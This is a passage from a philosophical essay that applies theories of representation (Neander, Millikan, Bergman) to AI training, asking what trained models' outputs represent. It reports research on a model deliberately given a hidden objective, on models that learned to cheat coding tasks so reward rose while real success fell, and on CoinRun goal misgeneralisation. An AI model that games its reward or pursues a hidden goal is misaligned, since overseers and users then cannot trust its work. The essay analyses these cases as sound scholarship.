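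The researchers set out to build a model with this hidden objective, so the result doesn't show that ordinary reward training would produce one. The model also did what its makers intended, even when it added chocolate to recipes that it didn't suit. If its outputs went against anyone's intention, it was that of an imagined designer who wanted a helpful assistant.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) adds evidence from models that learned to cheat in programming tasks. It compares the models' reward with a measure of whether they had really solved the task. When cheating began, the second measure stopped rising in some models and fell in others. The cheating also carried over to harder programming problems outside training, though less often than to easier ones. The models' outputs therefore continued to follow the proxy where the designers' aim, presumably working code, required something else.

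### Ways to break the tie

Philosophers have tried to derive a single answer from the history itself. Karen Neander asks what a mechanism responds to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It doesn't respond to food value, so it can't have been selected for doing so. On her view, the frog represents a small, dark, moving thing. Applied to CoinRun, this approach would favour whatever features of the screen made the actor go right.

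The drawback of Neander's approach is that many apparent mistakes no longer count as mistakes. A frog that snaps at a pellet has represented it correctly, and an agent that runs past a coin may have made no error either. Neander can still count some errors, such as when a brain-damaged frog misrepresents its own limbs and snaps at them. But her approach gives little support to the claim that an assistant's false answer is a failure. The assistant receives text and never responds directly to Australia, so truth seems to play no part in what its outputs represent, much as food value plays no part in what the frog represents.

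Ruth Millikan looks instead at the "consumer", the mechanism that uses a representation. The frog's internal signal guides its tongue, and in the past this fed frogs only when the tongue hit food. So the signal means that frog food is present, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong.

Paul Pietroski illustrates the objection with imaginary animals called kimu, which acquire, by mutation, a state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, which happens to keep them away from predators called snorf. The mutation spread only because it helped the kimu avoid snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents the absence of snorf, even if no living kimu could recognise one. But if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will walk over to it. The CoinRun agent is in a similar position when the coin moves,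 because what guides its behaviour no longer leads to what made that behaviour succeed in the past.

Artiga raises a different problem, which is that appealing to needs does not single out one property. Past dragonflies needed the insects they caught to be nutritious, small enough to catch and free of poison. With an AI assistant, it also isn't obvious who the consumer is. A patient who acts on an answer about a drug dose needs it to be true, but the rater whose reactions to similar answers changed the weights in training needed only something to score.

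Engineers have a more direct method, which is to try new inputs and see what the system does. This worked for CoinRun, BERT and the model with the hidden objective. But it tests what the system is disposed to do now, not how it came to be that way. A network that had the same weights by chance would get the same result on every test. A test result can be good evidence about training, because training produced the weights, but it can't by itself make one candidate the one training selected for.

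New inputs also help distinguish only between candidates that somebody has thought of. Moving the coin ruled out "reach the coin" but left "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues needed the permeable wall to tell those two apart. Other descriptions, such as "go right until next Tuesday, then go left", will always fit any finite set of tests. This is a general problem about evidence, and most people sensibly prefer "go right", but testing still only narrows the candidates and doesn't prove that just one remains.

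### Words, beliefs or the world

The same problem arises for language models. When an assistant says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, its answer fits the statistics of text, what people believe, and the facts. Philosophers disagree about which of these the assistant's internal states represent.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) emphasises that training on text produces states that closely encode the text's statistical structure, and cites evidence that models can be sensitive to the order and choice of words where only logic should matter. Against this general line of thought, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that people write what they do partly because of how the world is, so patterns in text also reflect the world.

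*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that training on text alone favours probable continuations, whereas in reward training, raters can reject an answer because of what it means. Such training can give a model the task of producing answers that track the truth. The ICML paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* instead ties a fine-tuned model's representations to human beliefs. It adds that, at least for understanding, a model may not need representations directed at the world to be competent about it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that models' connection to the world derives from human raters. He also thinks no purely linguistic test could distinguish a real connection from sufficiently good mastery of words.

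*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) illustrates the choice between beliefs and facts with a bank that uses a network called SmartCredit. Its designers trained it to match the credit scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. SmartCredit gives an applicant named Lucie a score of 550, and the bank tells her that this number represents her creditworthiness. But training compared the network's outputs only with the assessors' scores. If the assessors had consistently underrated people with irregular incomes, the network would have learned to do so too.

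It doesn't follow that SmartCredit's output is related only to the assessors' verdicts. The assessors presumably had some skill, so creditworthiness affected their verdicts, which affected the weights. The assistant's answer has a similar history. The facts about Australia influenced what people wrote and what raters believed, and both influenced training. There is a real question in the theory of meaning about which of these an output *represents*, but the output can depend causally on all of them, whichever one we call its content.

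### Where an observer comes in

In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Karl Bergman argues that the frog's signal has several contents at once and that a theory is not defective for implying this. Each content specifies one way the present case can resemble the past cases that explain why the detector survived. One is that a speck is flitting by, and another is that the speck is an insect. The result is a "mosaic" of standards, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is right in one respect and wrong in another. These contents don't contradict each other, because past specks were usually insects.

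Artiga objects that theories shouldn't give states many contents when science and common sense expect one. Bergman answers that researchers disagree about which one. Those who study how a frog processes images tend to pick the speck, while those who study how it survives tend to pick the insect. He suggests that each group uses a convenient shorthand for part of a more complicated reality. His approach risks allowing too many contents, and he admits that it seems to include the image on the frog's retina, which hardly anyone thinks the signal represents.

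Whether the relation is real depends less on whether content is indeterminate than on the kind of indeterminacy involved. The outputs may stand in several real relations, each to a definite thing. They may stand in one real relation to something with vague boundaries. Or the facts may leave a choice that an interpreter has to make, which is the only case where a mind supplies part of the relation.

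Most of the disputed cases seem to involve several real relations. The CoinRun actor's moves tracked a direction while its critic's estimates tracked a wall, and both were true regardless of how anyone interpreted them. The answer "Canberra" depends on the text the network learned from and on the raters' beliefs, and, through both, on the facts. Since these relations set different standards, a single answer can meet one and fail another. If raters share a mistake about a diet and the assistant repeats it, the answer matches their beliefs but is false. Asking whether the answer *really* succeeded is incomplete without saying by which standard, much as asking whether Simmias is tall is incomplete without saying compared with whom.

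When raters reward "helpful" or "polite" answers, what they reward is better described as vague. No precise point separates a polite answer from a curt one, and raters' scores don't create one. Bergman distinguishes this vagueness from his own kind of indeterminacy, drawing on Millikan's account of words like "tall", which people have used successfully of many heights without an exact cut-off. An assistant's manners can still depend on such a loose scoring practice, and the vagueness is in the scoring itself rather than added by later observers.

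An interpreter does add something when they claim a more specific relation than training established. If the coin is always in the same place, the agent's behaviour really does depend on what the two possible rewards have in common, which is points at the end of the level. But someone who says that training related the agent's moves to the coin *and not to the place* has added the last part themselves. They could defend it by pointing to the reward program or to what its designers wanted, but the difference between rewarding the coin and rewarding the place had no effect on the agent. If the coin lies elsewhere in some of the training levels and the agent learns to follow it, the more specific claim becomes true without an interpreter adding anything.

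*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model learns patterns in human language and that the human reader "supplies the semantic bridge" to the world. Even if this is right about meaning, the output's causal relation to training doesn't depend on the reader. If a reader takes "Canberra" to be the name of a racehorse, they understand the answer differently, but the same scores helped to produce it.

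The interpreter contributes most on questions that training left open. Bergman discusses a frog that reacts to a speck moving too fast for any frog to catch. No past success was quite like this, so it is unclear which rule from the past should apply. Similarly, an assistant may produce a mathematical proof too long for any expert to check, after training in which the proofs that convinced experts were always valid. The assistant's weights determine what it writes, but if the proof is convincing and wrong, the training scores alone can't determine whether the assistant has failed, because they never distinguished validity from persuasiveness. A critic who calls it a failure needs another standard, which may come from the designers if they wanted valid proofs. Otherwise, the critic has to supply it.
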